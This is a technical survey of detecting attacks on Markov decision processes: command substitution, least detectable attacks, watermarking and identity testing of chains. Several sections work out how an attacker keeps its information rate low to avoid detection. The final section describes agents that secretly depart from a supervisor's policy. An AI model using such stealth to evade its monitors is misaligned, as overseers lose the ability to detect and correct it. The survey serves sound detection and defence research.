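Detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the information rate, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the rate low. A system's exposure depends on how much reward an attacker can destroy at each information rate or, equivalently, on the lowest rate at which an attack can cause a given loss. An operator who knows the normal kernel and the attacker's available actions can work this out before any attack.

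Russo and Proutiere also bound the harm without considering detection. With discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and R*, an attack lowers the total discounted reward by at most 2γR*/(1 − γ)² times the largest total variation between the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state. The bound doesn't depend on the operator's policy. They take this as a hint that a robust policy may not always exist and that detection may be the better defence. But the bound is too loose to be strong evidence for either claim. For the machine with γ = 0.95, replacing "repair" with "idle" gives a total variation of 0.5 and a bound of 380, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20.

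### The least detectable attack for a given loss

It is easier to search for the least detectable attack using state-action frequencies than by varying the attack policy φ(b | s, a), because the information rate depends on φ twice, through the attacked kernel and through the stationary distribution that the kernel produces. The frequency ξ(s, a, b) is the long-run share of steps on which the system is in state s, the operator commands a and the attacker executes b. Under Attack A, ξ is 5/7 for Good with "run" replaced by the harsher setting, and 2/7 for Worn with "repair" left unchanged.

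A set of non-negative frequencies that add up to 1 describes a possible attack if, for every state s and command a,

Σ_b ξ(s, a, b) = π(a | s) Σ_{s′, a′, b} ξ(s′, a′, b) P(s | s′, b)

The right-hand side is the rate at which the system arrives in s, multiplied by the probability that the operator then commands a. (The equation in the paper's appendix has μ where it should have ξ.) The attack policy φ(b | s, a) is then ξ(s, a, b) divided by the sum of ξ(s, a, b′) over all b′.

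Russo and Proutiere use these frequencies to find an attack that holds the operator's average reward to ρ or less. They minimise

Σ ξ(s, a, b) KL( P(· | s, b), P(· | s, a) )

subject to the condition above and to Σ ξ(s, a, b) r(s, a) ≤ ρ. They also set ξ to zero for every substitution that could produce an impossible transition. Everything is linear in ξ, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even for large systems. They propose its minimum as a measure of how hard attacks are to detect, and suggest that operators use it to compare policies.

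However, the program minimises an upper bound on the information rate. It counts each substituted action separately, whereas the operator sees only the mixture. Suppose the commanded action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the attacker chooses with equal probability between two actions that lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture also leads to each state with probability 0.5, so the true rate is 0, but the bound is 0.368 nats per step. The operator therefore cannot rely on the program's minimum as a guarantee, because a different attack may cause the same loss at a lower rate.

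### The exact minimum is a convex program

Russo and Proutiere use the bound because they consider the exact problem hard. They argue that the information rate is convex in the frequencies, so the attacker would be maximising a convex function, which can have many local maxima. The appendix they refer to shows a difficulty only when the attacker discounts the reward but not the information rate. The attacker then needs two sets of frequencies, and the constraint that both come from the same attack policy is not convex.

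With average reward the difficulty disappears. The following argument is not in their paper. Define

x(s, a) = Σ_b ξ(s, a, b)

y(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ξ(s, a, b) P(s′ | s, b)

These are the long-run frequencies of each state and command, and of each triple of state, command and next state. The exact information rate is

I = Σ y(s, a, s′) ln [ y(s, a, s′) / ( x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) ) ]

Both x and y are linear in ξ, and y ln(y/x) is convex in x and y together. The rate is therefore convex in ξ, as the paper says, but the attacker wants to minimise it or keep it below a limit, not maximise it. Minimising a convex function under linear constraints is a convex program, so every local minimum is global. The same holds if the attacker maximises the loss at a fixed rate, and if reward and information rate have the same discount factor. *Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019), which studies agents that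 depart from a supervisor's instructions, similarly shows that finding the best deceptive policy under KL divergence requires only convex optimisation.

The choice of program matters in the machine example. The attacker can replace "run" with the harsher setting or "idle", and "repair" with "idle". To lower the average reward from 0.833 to 0.714, the linear program selects Attack A, at 0.0317 nats per step. The exact program finds an attack with the same loss at 0.0177 nats per step. This attack uses the harsher setting 53% of the time in Good and idles 24% of the time in Worn, which makes the probability of wear 0.153 and the probability of repair 0.382. The linear program does not select it because the program's bound for this attack is 0.0636 nats per step.

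The table gives both minima for several levels of loss, and the leading-order delay for an operator who knows the attack and allows one false alarm per million steps. The last column is this delay times the loss per step.

| Average reward under attack | Linear program, nats per step | Exact minimum, nats per step | Delay at the exact minimum, steps | Total loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
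| 0.80 | 0.0089 | 0.0016 | 8,640 | 288 |
| 0.714 | 0.0317 | 0.0177 | 780 | 93 |
| 0.60 | 0.138 | 0.060 | 232 | 54 |
| 0.50 | 0.230 | 0.119 | 117 | 39 |

For small losses, the linear program's minimum information rate is proportional to the loss, but the exact minimum is roughly proportional to the square of the loss. An attacker who executes a harmful substitution half as often does about half the damage per step but yields only about a quarter of the evidence. Detection then takes about four times as long, so the attacker does about twice as much damage before the alarm. Smaller attacks therefore do more total damage before detection, provided that the system runs long enough. An operator who relied on the linear program would miss this, because a rate proportional to the loss implies that every small attack does the same total damage before the alarm.

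### A limit on the harm

The operator can also get a guarantee without solving any program. Let H be the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states in normal operation. For the machine, starting in Good instead of Worn is worth 5/3 in total. If the reward depends only on the state and the command, then

loss in average reward ≤ H √(I/2)

This bound is not in the papers either, but its proof is short. On each step, the attack shifts the next state's distribution by some total variation, which lowers the expected future reward by at most H times that amount. The loss in average reward is the long-run average of these reductions. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation on each step is at most the square root of half that step's KL divergence, and the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

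The bound implies that an attack on the machine needs an information rate of at least 0.0102 nats per step to lower the average reward to 0.714. The true minimum is 0.0177, so the bound is conservative by a factor of about 1.7. H is large when a system recovers slowly from a bad state, and an attacker can do more harm to such a system at the same information rate.

The bound also requires the operator's losses to depend on what the operator records. If they depend on the executed action, an attacker may be able to do harm at an information rate of zero. Santi and colleagues therefore divide the loss from an attack into the most the attacker can cause without changing the state chain and the extra loss the attacker can cause by accepting some risk of detection.

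### The inventory experiment

Russo and Proutiere simulated an inventory problem in which a store can hold 35 items. Daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with mean 6. Each order costs 3 plus 2 per item, each item sells for 4, and holding an item in stock costs 2. The operator follows the best policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and the attacker uses the same discount factor. The attacks began after 25 steps, when the system had settled into its stationary distribution, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

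The detectability-bounded attack took about three times as long to detect as the size-bounded one. It was randomised, and its limit applied to the discounted version of the upper bound. Russo and Proutiere also tested a deterministic attack with a detectability penalty of weight 6.2, which did similar damage. The randomised attack was the hardest of the three to detect, both for a CUSUM detector that was given the attack and for a detector that had to estimate it. Across the range of settings, randomised attacks also did more damage and had lower information rates.

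When the penalty weight passed about 12, the long-run information rate of the deterministic attacks dropped from 0.56 nats per step directly to zero. A finite system has only finitely many deterministic attacks, so there may be none between a conspicuous attack and a harmless one. Randomising gives the attacker intermediate options.

These results date from 2021. Russo and Proutiere optimised the randomised attack against the upper bound, so it was not the best possible. An attack found by solving the exact program could do at least as much harm at the same information rate.

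In 2025, Santi and colleagues returned to the trade-off for an operator who records only the states. Their attacker knows the threshold of the operator's Hoeffding test and looks for the attack that lowers the average reward most while β falls no faster than a chosen rate. They state this as an optimisation problem but give no solution method or simulations. The convexity argument above does not apply because the attacked chain is the second argument of the KL divergence in their constraint.

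### Choosing a policy with less harmful neighbours

The operator's own policy affects how much harm an attacker can do at a given information rate. Santi and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the system's behaviour close to normal, so the operator should consider how much harm nearby behaviour would do. A policy with a slightly lower reward may be the better choice if the policies near it do less harm.

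For example, suppose the machine's operator can buy a service contract that costs 0.07 per step and raises the probability of repair from 0.5 to 0.9. The machine would then be Good 90% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.83 after the fee, slightly below the original 0.833. But H would fall from 5/3 to 1, because breakdowns would be shorter. At an information rate of 0.0177, an attacker can reduce the original machine's average reward to 0.714. With the contract, the bound guarantees an average reward of at least 0.736 at the same rate.

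Finding the best such policy is harder than finding the best attack, because the operator has to anticipate the attacker's response to each policy. *Deception in Supervisory Control* shows that the resulting problem is not convex, and the method it proposes finds only a locally optimal policy.

### Randomising the commands

A watermark is a random variation that the operator adds to the commands so that genuine observations show its effects. *A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems* (Tang, Song and Gupta, 2021) extends the idea from linear control systems to finite MDPs. The attacker in this paper falsifies the states the operator sees, rather than replacing commands, and knows the operator's policy and the distribution of the watermark but not the commands actually drawn.

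Without a watermark, an operator with a deterministic policy has no defence against this attacker, who can predict every command, simulate a system that obeys it and report the simulated states. Tang and colleagues therefore have the operator follow the usual policy with probability 1 − κ and a different, random policy with probability κ (β in their notation). The attacker now has to guess the commands, so some of the reported states will not fit the commands the operator gave. The detector estimates the probability of each reported state given the previous report and command, compares the estimates with the normal kernel, and accumulates the evidence as in CUSUM.

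Tang and colleagues prove that the mean time to false alarm grows at least as fast as e^(c/4), apart from a factor that grows more slowly, where c is the alarm threshold. The mean delay is at most about (c + a constant) / I, where I is the information rate. Together, these results guarantee a mean delay of at most about 4 ln T̄ / I to leading order, where T̄ is the required mean time to false alarm. This is four times Lai's bound. The constant contains the inverse square of the smallest command probability, so the guarantee is very weak when the watermark is weak.

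The cost of a weak watermark is proportional to κ. (Their formula for the cost includes the effect on future states but omits the direct effect of the changed commands on the current step's cost. Including it adds another term proportional to κ.)

In their simulation, a sensor is active on the next step with probability 0.2 in economy mode and 0.8 in performance mode. A controller chooses the mode according to the length of a queue, and the watermark reverses its choice with probability κ. For an attacker who simulates the sensor, the information rate is about 0.008 nats per step for κ = 0.01, 0.040 for κ = 0.05 and 0.077 for κ = 0.1. The information rate and the performance lost to the watermark are both nearly proportional to κ, and even a weak watermark eventually exposes the attacker.

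In 100,000 runs per setting, Tang and colleagues found little further reduction in delay once κ exceeded 0.05. With c = 15, the mean time to false alarm was at least 7,500 steps, even with every run cut off at 10,000. The leading term of their theoretical guarantee at this threshold is below 50 steps, which is far too low to help in choosing a threshold.

The watermark works only while the commands are secret. Rani (2023) notes in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* that an attacker who knew the whole system and could see the control actions could falsify observations undetectably. An attacker on the control channel reads each command before replacing it, so randomizing the commands does not keep them secret. Random commands can still help, because to go undetected the attacker must make the attacked kernel match the normal one for every command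 the operator might give. A watermark would also catch a faulty or hostile actuator that ignores its commands, since the next state would no longer depend on them.

### The conflict between reward and detection

The policy that earns the most reward may be poor for detecting changes. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, study this conflict in a system with no attacker, whose kernel changes once, at an unknown time, to another known kernel. To maximize overall reward, the controller has to detect the change soon without sacrificing too much reward beforehand.

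Their strategy keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change and compares it with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the controller follows the best policy for the original system. Between the two, it has some reason to suspect a change, so it sacrifices some performance to use commands that reveal more about which kernel is operating. Above the upper threshold, it adopts the best policy for the changed system.

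In the middle range, the controller picks, in each state, the action with the largest KL divergence between its next-state distributions under the two kernels, taking the changed kernel as the first argument. This policy does not always maximise the information rate, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as doing so, because an action that yields little evidence now may lead to a state where the next action yields much more. The controller can find a policy that does maximise the rate by solving an ordinary MDP under the changed kernel, with the KL divergence as the reward.

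They tested the strategy on an inventory problem in which demand changes from a Poisson to a uniform distribution, with a probability of 0.01 per step. For a store with room for 20 items and a penalty of 200 for each lost sale, the average discounted costs over 1,000 runs were:

| Strategy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Told when the change happens | 4,229 |
| Two thresholds | 5,051 |
| Approximate solution of the full planning problem | 5,144 |
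| Usual policy until the alarm | 5,678 |

The second threshold cut the extra cost of not knowing when the change happens by 43%. Across the six settings in the experiment, the reduction ranged from 29% to 43%. It was smallest where the usual policy had an information rate of 1.61 nats per step, close to the 1.72 of the more revealing policy. Banerjee and colleagues tuned the thresholds for the lowest cost in each setting, so an operator who had to choose them in advance might get a smaller reduction.

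An attack is harder to detect than a change in demand. The operator rarely knows the attacked kernel. For that case, Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the largest worst-case divergence over all sufficiently different kernels, but they don't test the idea. An attacker on the control channel sees the same states and commands as the operator, so one who also knows the detector can calculate the running measure and stop interfering before it reaches the lower threshold.

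### Substitutions that no command can expose

None of these measures can detect an attacker who replaces an action with another that has the same next-state and reward distributions. The log-likelihood ratio then stays at zero, no matter which commands the operator gives or how randomly the operator chooses them.

Such a substitution does harm only through effects the operator does not record. For example, the replacement action might use more fuel or cause wear that the model's states do not include. If another action will do, the operator can stop commanding the one that has a harmful replacement. The operator can also change the equipment so that it cannot perform the replacement. Otherwise, detection requires a new measurement, such as a fuel gauge reading, that distinguishes the two actions.

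## How long the record must be when mixing is slow or states are rare

The ergodic theorem guarantees that the average evidence per step converges to the information rate, but it gives no bound on how long this takes. Convergence can be slow when the system rarely moves between parts of its state space or rarely visits the states that the attack affects.

### Two blocks with rare switches

Suppose the machine makes one of two products, and the product changes with probability 1 in 10,000 at every step, whatever the machine's condition. The chain now has four states, Good and Worn for each product, and the two states for each product form a block. An attacker carries out Attack A only while the machine makes product 2. The chain is ergodic and spends half its time in each block, so the information rate is half that of Attack A, or 0.0159 nats per step.

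A record that begins in block 1 has the same distribution with and without the attack until the machine enters block 2, which takes 10,000 steps on average. No test can therefore get α + β below the probability that the machine has not entered block 2 by the end of the record.

| Steps | Probability of no visit to block 2 | Average evidence, in nats | Information rate times steps |
|---|---|---|---|
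| 1,000 | 0.905 | 1.5 | 15.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 90 | 159 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 1,510 | 1,590 |

About 90% of 1,000-step records contain no evidence at all. An operator going by the information rate alone would expect about 16 nats from a record of that length, which is usually enough to decide whether there is an attack.

The leading-order formula for detection delay fails in the same way. For one false alarm per million steps, it gives a delay of 871 steps. If the attack begins while the machine is in block 1, the wait for block 2 alone averages 10,000 steps. Lai's bound is still correct as the required time between false alarms, T̄, goes to infinity, because the wait stays the same while ln T̄ / I keeps growing. But the formula's delay reaches 10,000 steps only when T̄ is about 10⁶⁹.

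### Testing against a reference chain

Computer scientists study the required record length as identity testing. The tester has a known reference chain and a single record from an unknown chain with the same states. It must decide whether the two chains are identical or differ by more than ε, and may give either answer if they differ by less. Like Hoeffding's test, identity testing requires no model of the attack, but it gives guarantees for records of finite length rather than error exponents.

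Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, measure the difference between two chains by the total variation between their next-state distributions, taken in the state where it is largest. (Their definitions and proofs disagree by a factor of 2, which affects only the constants.) Their test has two parts:

1. Count the visits to each state, and answer "attack" if any count differs from its expected value by more than half.
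2. For each state, collect the states that followed it, which are independent draws, and apply a standard test for such draws.

Attack A fails the first part in a long record because it raises the share of time in Worn by 71%. Attack B passes the first part but fails the second.

Let d be the number of states, π\* the smallest stationary probability in the reference chain and t_mix its mixing time, the number of steps after which the state distribution is within total variation 1/4 of the stationary one from any start. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the test needs a record of length

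(1/π\*) × max{ √d/ε², t_mix }

The first term comes from the rarest state. Testing independent draws with d possible values takes about √d/ε² draws, and the rarest state yields one every 1/π\* steps on average. The second term comes from slow mixing. The visit counts settle near their expected values only after about t_mix/π\* steps. Before then, even a normal system could fail the first part of the test.

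For a chain with 100 states, a mixing time of 50 steps and a rarest state that it visits once in 1,000 steps, setting ε = 0.1 makes the first term 1,000,000 steps and the second 50,000. The mixing time therefore doesn't matter unless it exceeds 1,000 steps. Estimating the whole kernel to the same accuracy would take about 10 million steps, because the first term would contain d instead of √d.

The mixing term dominates in the two-block chain, which has four states, π\* = 1/12 and t_mix = 3,466. For ε = 0.1, the first term gives 2,400 steps and the second, the mixing term, gives about 41,600. This is close to the direct calculation, in which the probability of never visiting block 2 falls to 1% after about 46,000 steps.

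### How much of this is unavoidable

Wolfer and Kontorovich also prove that, for some chains, every test needs a record of at least about

max{ √d/(ε²π\*), d × t_mix }

steps. They prove each term with its own construction. For the first, all the ordinary states lead to one special state with the same small probability, and the two chains differ only in what happens after the special state. Every other step is uninformative.

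For the second term, a third of the states form an inner group, and each inner state has two outer states attached to it. The chain moves between inner states with probability η per step, so its mixing time is roughly 1/η. The unknown chain differs from the reference only around one inner state. In a record of up to d/(120η) steps, the chain has at least a one-in-five chance of visiting fewer than half of the inner states, so it can easily miss the altered one. The two-block example has the same problem, but with only two blocks to visit.

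The upper and lower bounds match when all states are about equally frequent, because 1/π\* is then about d, but they can differ when some states are rare. If the mixing time of the 100-state chain were 10,000 instead of 50, the upper bound would be 10 million steps and the lower bound 1 million.

Many systems can reach only a few states in one step from any given state, and the test then needs a shorter record. For a random walk on a network in which every state has k neighbours, Wolfer and Kontorovich replace √d with √k in the first term. With 100 states and four neighbours each, this reduces the term by a factor of 5.

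Their result assumes nothing about the unknown chain, which is its most useful feature for an operator. The required record length depends only on the reference chain, which the operator knows. For example, if an attack traps the system in one part of its state space, the test detects it because the other states get too few visits.

The test also extends to records that include the commands, although the paper does not cover them. The operator applies the second part to each pair of state and command. If the operator gives a command only 1% of the time in some state, that pair is 100 times rarer than the state itself and takes correspondingly longer to test.

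The constants these formulas leave out can be large. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a bound, with explicit constants, on the error in estimated transition probabilities. Suppose the machine's operator raises the alarm when the estimated next-state distribution in either state is more than 0.05 from the normal one in total variation. The bound guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 0.05 after about 97,000 steps. Under a normal approximation, about 2,300 steps would be enough. The formulas are therefore better for comparing systems than for choosing a record length.

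### A distance suited to a single record

The distance that Wolfer and Kontorovich use is 0.1 for Attack A whether the attacker alters the machine in both blocks or only in block 2, although the second attack can take far longer to detect. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, propose a distance that reflects this. For each pair of states, they multiply the two chains' transition probabilities and take the square root:

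M(s, s′) = √( T(s, s′) T_Q(s, s′) )

The distance is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of M.

The definition comes from a measure of similarity between two distributions. To compute it, the two probabilities of each outcome are multiplied, and the square roots of these products are summed over all outcomes. The similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no outcomes. For records of n steps from a given starting state, it is the sum of that state's row in Mⁿ. From the least favourable starting state, it falls roughly as ρⁿ.

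For Attack A on the original machine, ρ is 0.9922 and the distance is 0.0078. The distance is also the rate at which both error probabilities fall when the operator sets the threshold to zero. When the attack affects only block 2, the distance drops to about 0.0001, the inverse of which is the 10,000-step wait. The distance suits an operator who has one record and cannot choose where it starts, because the eigenvalue reflects the worst starting point. It is zero if the two chains share a closed group of states with identical transitions, since a record that starts there never reveals the difference.

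Daskalakis and colleagues prove their main results for symmetric chains, in which moving from s to s′ is as likely as moving from s′ to s. The stationary distribution is then uniform, so no state is rare. Distinguishing two known symmetric chains at distance ε takes about 1/ε steps from any starting state, up to a factor of log d.

The distance can be misleading for other chains. Suppose a robot patrols a ring of 1,000 stations in a fixed order, and an attacker alters one station so that the robot never leaves it. The distance is 1, the largest possible value. But a robot that starts at a random station takes about 500 steps on average to reach the altered one, and its moves are normal until then.

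### Hitting times

When the operator does not know the attacked chain, the test by Daskalakis and colleagues needs a record of about H + d/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. The hitting time H is the largest expected number of steps from one state to another. The test picks states uniformly at random and looks up what followed them in the record, so the record has to contain every state. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that some chains require about d/ε steps whatever the test, and conjectured that the dependence on hitting time was unnecessary.

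Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett (2019), in *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting*, removed the dependence on hitting time. They divide the reference chain into groups of states that are well connected internally but poorly connected to the rest, plus at most one leftover set that the chain leaves quickly. They then test a group with enough visits in the record. This takes about d/ε⁴ steps.

This does not solve the two-block problem. After a long stay in block 1, such a test could classify that block as normal and report "no attack". That answer would be allowed, because the test has to detect only attacks that are more than ε from normal operation, and an attack confined to block 2 is only 0.0001 away. Lowering ε to 0.0001 would require the test to detect the attack, but for four states d/ε⁴ is then 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. For a symmetric four-state chain with the same switching probability, H + d/ε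 is only about 50,000.

*Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) extends the method to reversible chains, in which the long-run frequency of moves from s to s′ equals that of moves from s′ to s. The test needs about 1/(ε⁴π\*) steps, and every state's stationary probability must be within a fraction ε/2 of its normal value. The machine is reversible under both attacks, but only Attack B meets the requirement on stationary probabilities. Attack A changes the share of time in Worn too much for any permitted ε. Fried and Wolfer point out that this requirement is unnecessary if the operator has an upper bound on the mixing times of both chains.

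These methods also require the attacked chain to be symmetric or reversible, which an attacker has no reason to ensure. The results of Wolfer and Kontorovich are therefore safer to use for detecting attacks, though they may require longer records.

### Cover times and several records

A periodic chain, such as the depot robot's, has no finite mixing time. Chan and colleagues extended identity testing to every irreducible chain by replacing the mixing time with the k-cover time, the expected number of steps until the chain has visited every state at least k times. *On the α-lazy version of Markov chains in estimation and testing problems* (2021) reports that the k-cover time is at most about t_cov + k/π\*, up to logarithmic factors, where t_cov is the cover time for k = 1.

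The cover time of a finite irreducible chain is finite, as *The Cover Time of a (Multiple) Markov Chain with Rational Transition Probabilities* (2021) notes. For the robot with a depot and two equally likely sites, the cover time is 5 steps when the robot starts at the depot. For the two-block chain, it is a little over 10,000 steps. If each state needs √d/ε² = 200 visits, t_cov + k/π\* is about 12,400 steps, well below the 41,600 that the mixing time gives.

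With several independent records, each can be shorter. Hermon and Sousi (2021) prove in *Covering a graph with independent walks* that using k independent walks on a reversible chain, each starting from the stationary distribution, reduces the cover time by at least about a factor of k. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) uses the corresponding joint k-cover time to analyse tests based on several records.

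The starting points matter as much as the number of records. Suppose the operator observes ten machines under the same attack for 1,000 steps each. If they start from the stationary distribution, the probability that none of them is ever in block 2 is 0.0004. For a single machine that also starts from the stationary distribution and is observed for 10,000 steps, it is 0.18. But if all ten start in block 1, the probability is 0.37, the same as for a single machine that starts there and runs for 10,000 steps.

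### Estimating the mixing time from the record

An operator who knows the normal kernel can compute its mixing time, but one who has to learn the kernel from data must estimate the mixing time. Either operator would also have to estimate how quickly an attacked system mixes.

Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, gave the first method for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time of a finite reversible chain from one record, with no prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. They work with the spectral gap γ, which is one minus the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than the eigenvalue 1. The mixing time satisfies

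(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π\*)

The original machine has eigenvalues 1 and 0.4, so γ = 0.6. The mixing time must therefore lie between 0.5 and 5.3 steps, and its true value is 2.

If the operator estimates γ from the transition counts, the margin of error depends on γ and π\*, which are unknown, and grows without limit as either approaches zero. Hsu and colleagues avoid this circularity by estimating each state's transition probabilities separately. The accuracy of those estimates depends only on how often the state appears in the record, which the operator can count.

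They also show that for some chains with d states, no method can estimate γ to within a constant factor until the record contains each state about (log d)/γ times on average. Their estimator needs about 1/(π\*γ³) steps for this accuracy. The extended version, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017), reduces this to about 1/(π\*γ).

Without reversibility, eigenvalues can be much more sensitive to errors in the matrix. Hsu and colleagues note that the direct approach then gives an interval whose width shrinks only as n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the record length and d is the number of states. With ten states, halving the width would take a record about a million times as long.

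Another option is to estimate the average mixing time, which weights starting states by their stationary probabilities instead of taking the worst one. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) shows how to do this from one record. But Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, prove that the required length is proportional to the worst-case mixing time for some chains. In one of their constructions, which has two regions with rare switches between them, the record must be at least 24 worst-case mixing times long for a threshold of 1/20, a tolerance of 1% around it and an error probability of 0.01. A more general result in the paper has a constant of nearly 10¹⁷ in the denominator, so it shows how the length scales but gives no useful minimum.

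A short average mixing time also doesn't guarantee that a record will soon reach a rarely visited region. Suppose the machine enters block 2 with probability 0.0001 per step, as before, but leaves it with probability 0.0009, so that it spends 10% of its time there. With the usual threshold of 1/4, the average mixing time is at most two steps, but a record that begins in block 1 still takes 10,000 steps on average to reach block 2.

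### Regions the system has not visited

No method can remove uncertainty about states the record never reaches. In the original two-block chain, 90% of the 1,000-step records that start in block 1 stay there. An operator who did not know that block 2 existed would estimate a mixing time of about 2 steps from such a record, when the true value is 3,466.

The same problem arises at every record length. For any record of n steps, another chain could behave identically on the recorded states but also enter a further region with probability q per step. It would produce the same record with (1 − q)ⁿ times the original chain's probability. If q is 1/n, this factor is about 0.37, so the record is only weak evidence against such a region. At the 95% confidence level, n steps without a visit rule out only values of q above about 3/n. After 10,000 steps, the system could still have a region that it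 enters once in 3,400 steps on average, and it could behave in any way there.

The operator can detect an attack sooner by choosing where the system starts. *Estimating Hitting Times Locally At Scale* (2025) describes a test of whether a chain mixes within a given number of steps. The test compares the distributions reached from different starting states, and it requires the ability to sample from any chosen state. In the two-block example, the operator could switch the machine to product 2. Detecting the attack would then take about as long as detecting Attack A on the original machine. This works only for regions that the operator knows about and can reach.

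## Several stationary distributions, absorbing states and attacks that change over time

In the two-block example, the machine changed products about once in 10,000 steps. If it never changes products, the chain is no longer ergodic, and its long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. Russo and Proutiere assume a single stationary distribution, but remark in their appendix, without explaining how, that their methods extend to several. The information rate can be extended to this case, but it then no longer determines how well an operator can detect the attack.

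### A separate rate for each closed class

A closed class is a set of states that the system can move between but never leave. Every finite chain eventually enters a closed class and stays there. States outside the closed classes are transient, meaning that the system visits them only finitely many times. Each closed class has its own stationary distribution, and any weighted average of these distributions is also stationary.

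Once the attacked system enters a closed class C, the ergodic theorem applies within C, so the average log-likelihood ratio per step converges to the information rate calculated with the attacked chain's stationary distribution on C. This limit is random because it depends on which class the system enters. The KL divergence of the whole record, divided by its length, converges to the average of the classes' information rates, weighted by the probability of entering each class.

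This average can be misleading. Suppose a technician permanently sets the machine to make product 1 with probability 0.9 or product 2 with probability 0.1, and an attacker carries out Attack A only on product 2. The average rate is 0.1 × 0.0317 = 0.0032 nats per step, so the KL divergence is about 32 nats after 10,000 steps and 3,200 after a million. In an ergodic chain, the operator would almost certainly have detected the attack by then. In this example, 90% of the records come from product 1, which the attack does not affect, so α + β is at least 0.9 for a record of any length.

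If the attack affects every class, the operator will eventually detect it. As long as the attack doesn't change the probabilities of entering the classes, the smallest possible α + β is the average of the smallest sums within the classes, weighted by those probabilities. Each of these sums falls exponentially with the length of the record, so in a long record nearly all errors come from the class whose sum falls most slowly.

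For example, suppose the two products are equally likely. The attacker carries out Attack A on product 2 but raises the probability of wear on product 1 only from 0.1 to 0.11. The rates are 0.0317 nats per step for product 2 and 0.00044 for product 1. For one false alarm per million steps, the leading-order delays are 436 steps for product 2 and about 31,200 for product 1, an average of 15,800. An operator who used the average rate would expect a delay of only 860 steps.

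### When a changed transition matrix escapes detection

Santi and colleagues prove that a long enough record always reveals a changed transition matrix, but their theorem requires the system to keep returning to every state. They ensure this by assuming that all states form a single recurrent class under every policy.

A unique stationary distribution would not guarantee continuing evidence of an attack. A chain with one closed class and some transient states has a unique stationary distribution, but the system eventually stops visiting the transient states. If the attacker changes only the transition probabilities out of those states, observations after that point provide no further evidence of the attack.

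For a finite chain and an unchanging attack, the correct condition is that the attacked system is certain to either make a transition that is impossible in normal operation or enter a closed class in which the attacker has changed at least one transition probability. Otherwise, α + β stays above some positive value however long the record is.

### Attacks that change the closed classes

An attacker can create a closed class by preventing the system from leaving a set of states. If the attacker replaces every "repair" with "idle", the machine stays in Worn forever. Each further step in Worn adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, and a normal machine would stay there for ten more steps with probability about 0.001.

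Detection takes much longer if the normal system rarely leaves the set, as in a nearly disconnected chain. Suppose an attacker blocks the product changes that normally happen once in 10,000 steps. Each step without a change contributes only 0.0001 nats. If the operator raises the alarm after 30,000 steps without a change, the false-alarm probability is 0.05.

If an attack opens a closed class, the system can leave that class only by a transition that is impossible in normal operation, so the first departure proves that an attack is taking place. An attack that satisfies absolute continuity therefore leaves every closed set of states closed. It can split a closed class or create a new one from transient states, but it can't reduce the number of closed classes.

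The most harmful option may be to change which class the system enters. Suppose the attacker interferes only with the initial setting, so that the machine makes each product with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The setting contributes

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

on average, and no later step contributes anything. The information rate is zero, and α + β never falls below 0.6. But if product 1 earns 1 more per step than product 2, the attack costs the operator an average of 0.4 per step forever.

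The earlier bound on harm, H √(I/2), gives no protection here, because H is infinite when two closed classes have different average rewards.

### Processes that end

A state is absorbing if the system never leaves it, so an absorbing state is a closed class by itself. Many tasks have one, such as "delivered" or "scrapped". If the process is certain to reach an absorbing state, the evidence comes only from the steps before it does. Karabag and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the whole attacked record from the normal one is

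K = Σ_s N_Q(s) D(s)

where N_Q(s) is the expected number of visits to s under attack and D(s) is the divergence of the attacked next-state distribution from the normal one in s. Expected visits take the place of the long-run shares of time in the information rate.

Suppose the machine performs a job that ends with probability 0.25 after each step from Good, whether or not the machine wears on that step. It then makes an average of four such steps per job. Under Attack A, each of these steps contributes 0.0444 nats on average, so K is 0.178 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, α + β is at least 0.70. The true minimum, found by adding up the probabilities of the possible records, is about 0.79.

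Watching more jobs adds evidence, but watching the machine after a job has ended does not. If the machine keeps starting new jobs and the attack continues, the evidence grows by 0.178 nats per job. To leading order, detection takes about 78 jobs at a false alarm rate of one per million jobs. The limit on evidence therefore matters most for tasks that happen once, or when the attacker interferes with only a few of many jobs.

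### Deception in supervisory control

Karabag and colleagues study a setting in which a supervisor gives an agent a reference policy, and the agent may secretly follow a different policy to achieve its own goal. Both know the MDP. The supervisor sees the transitions between states but not the agent's actions. Each side's task is to reach certain states, possibly in a certain order.

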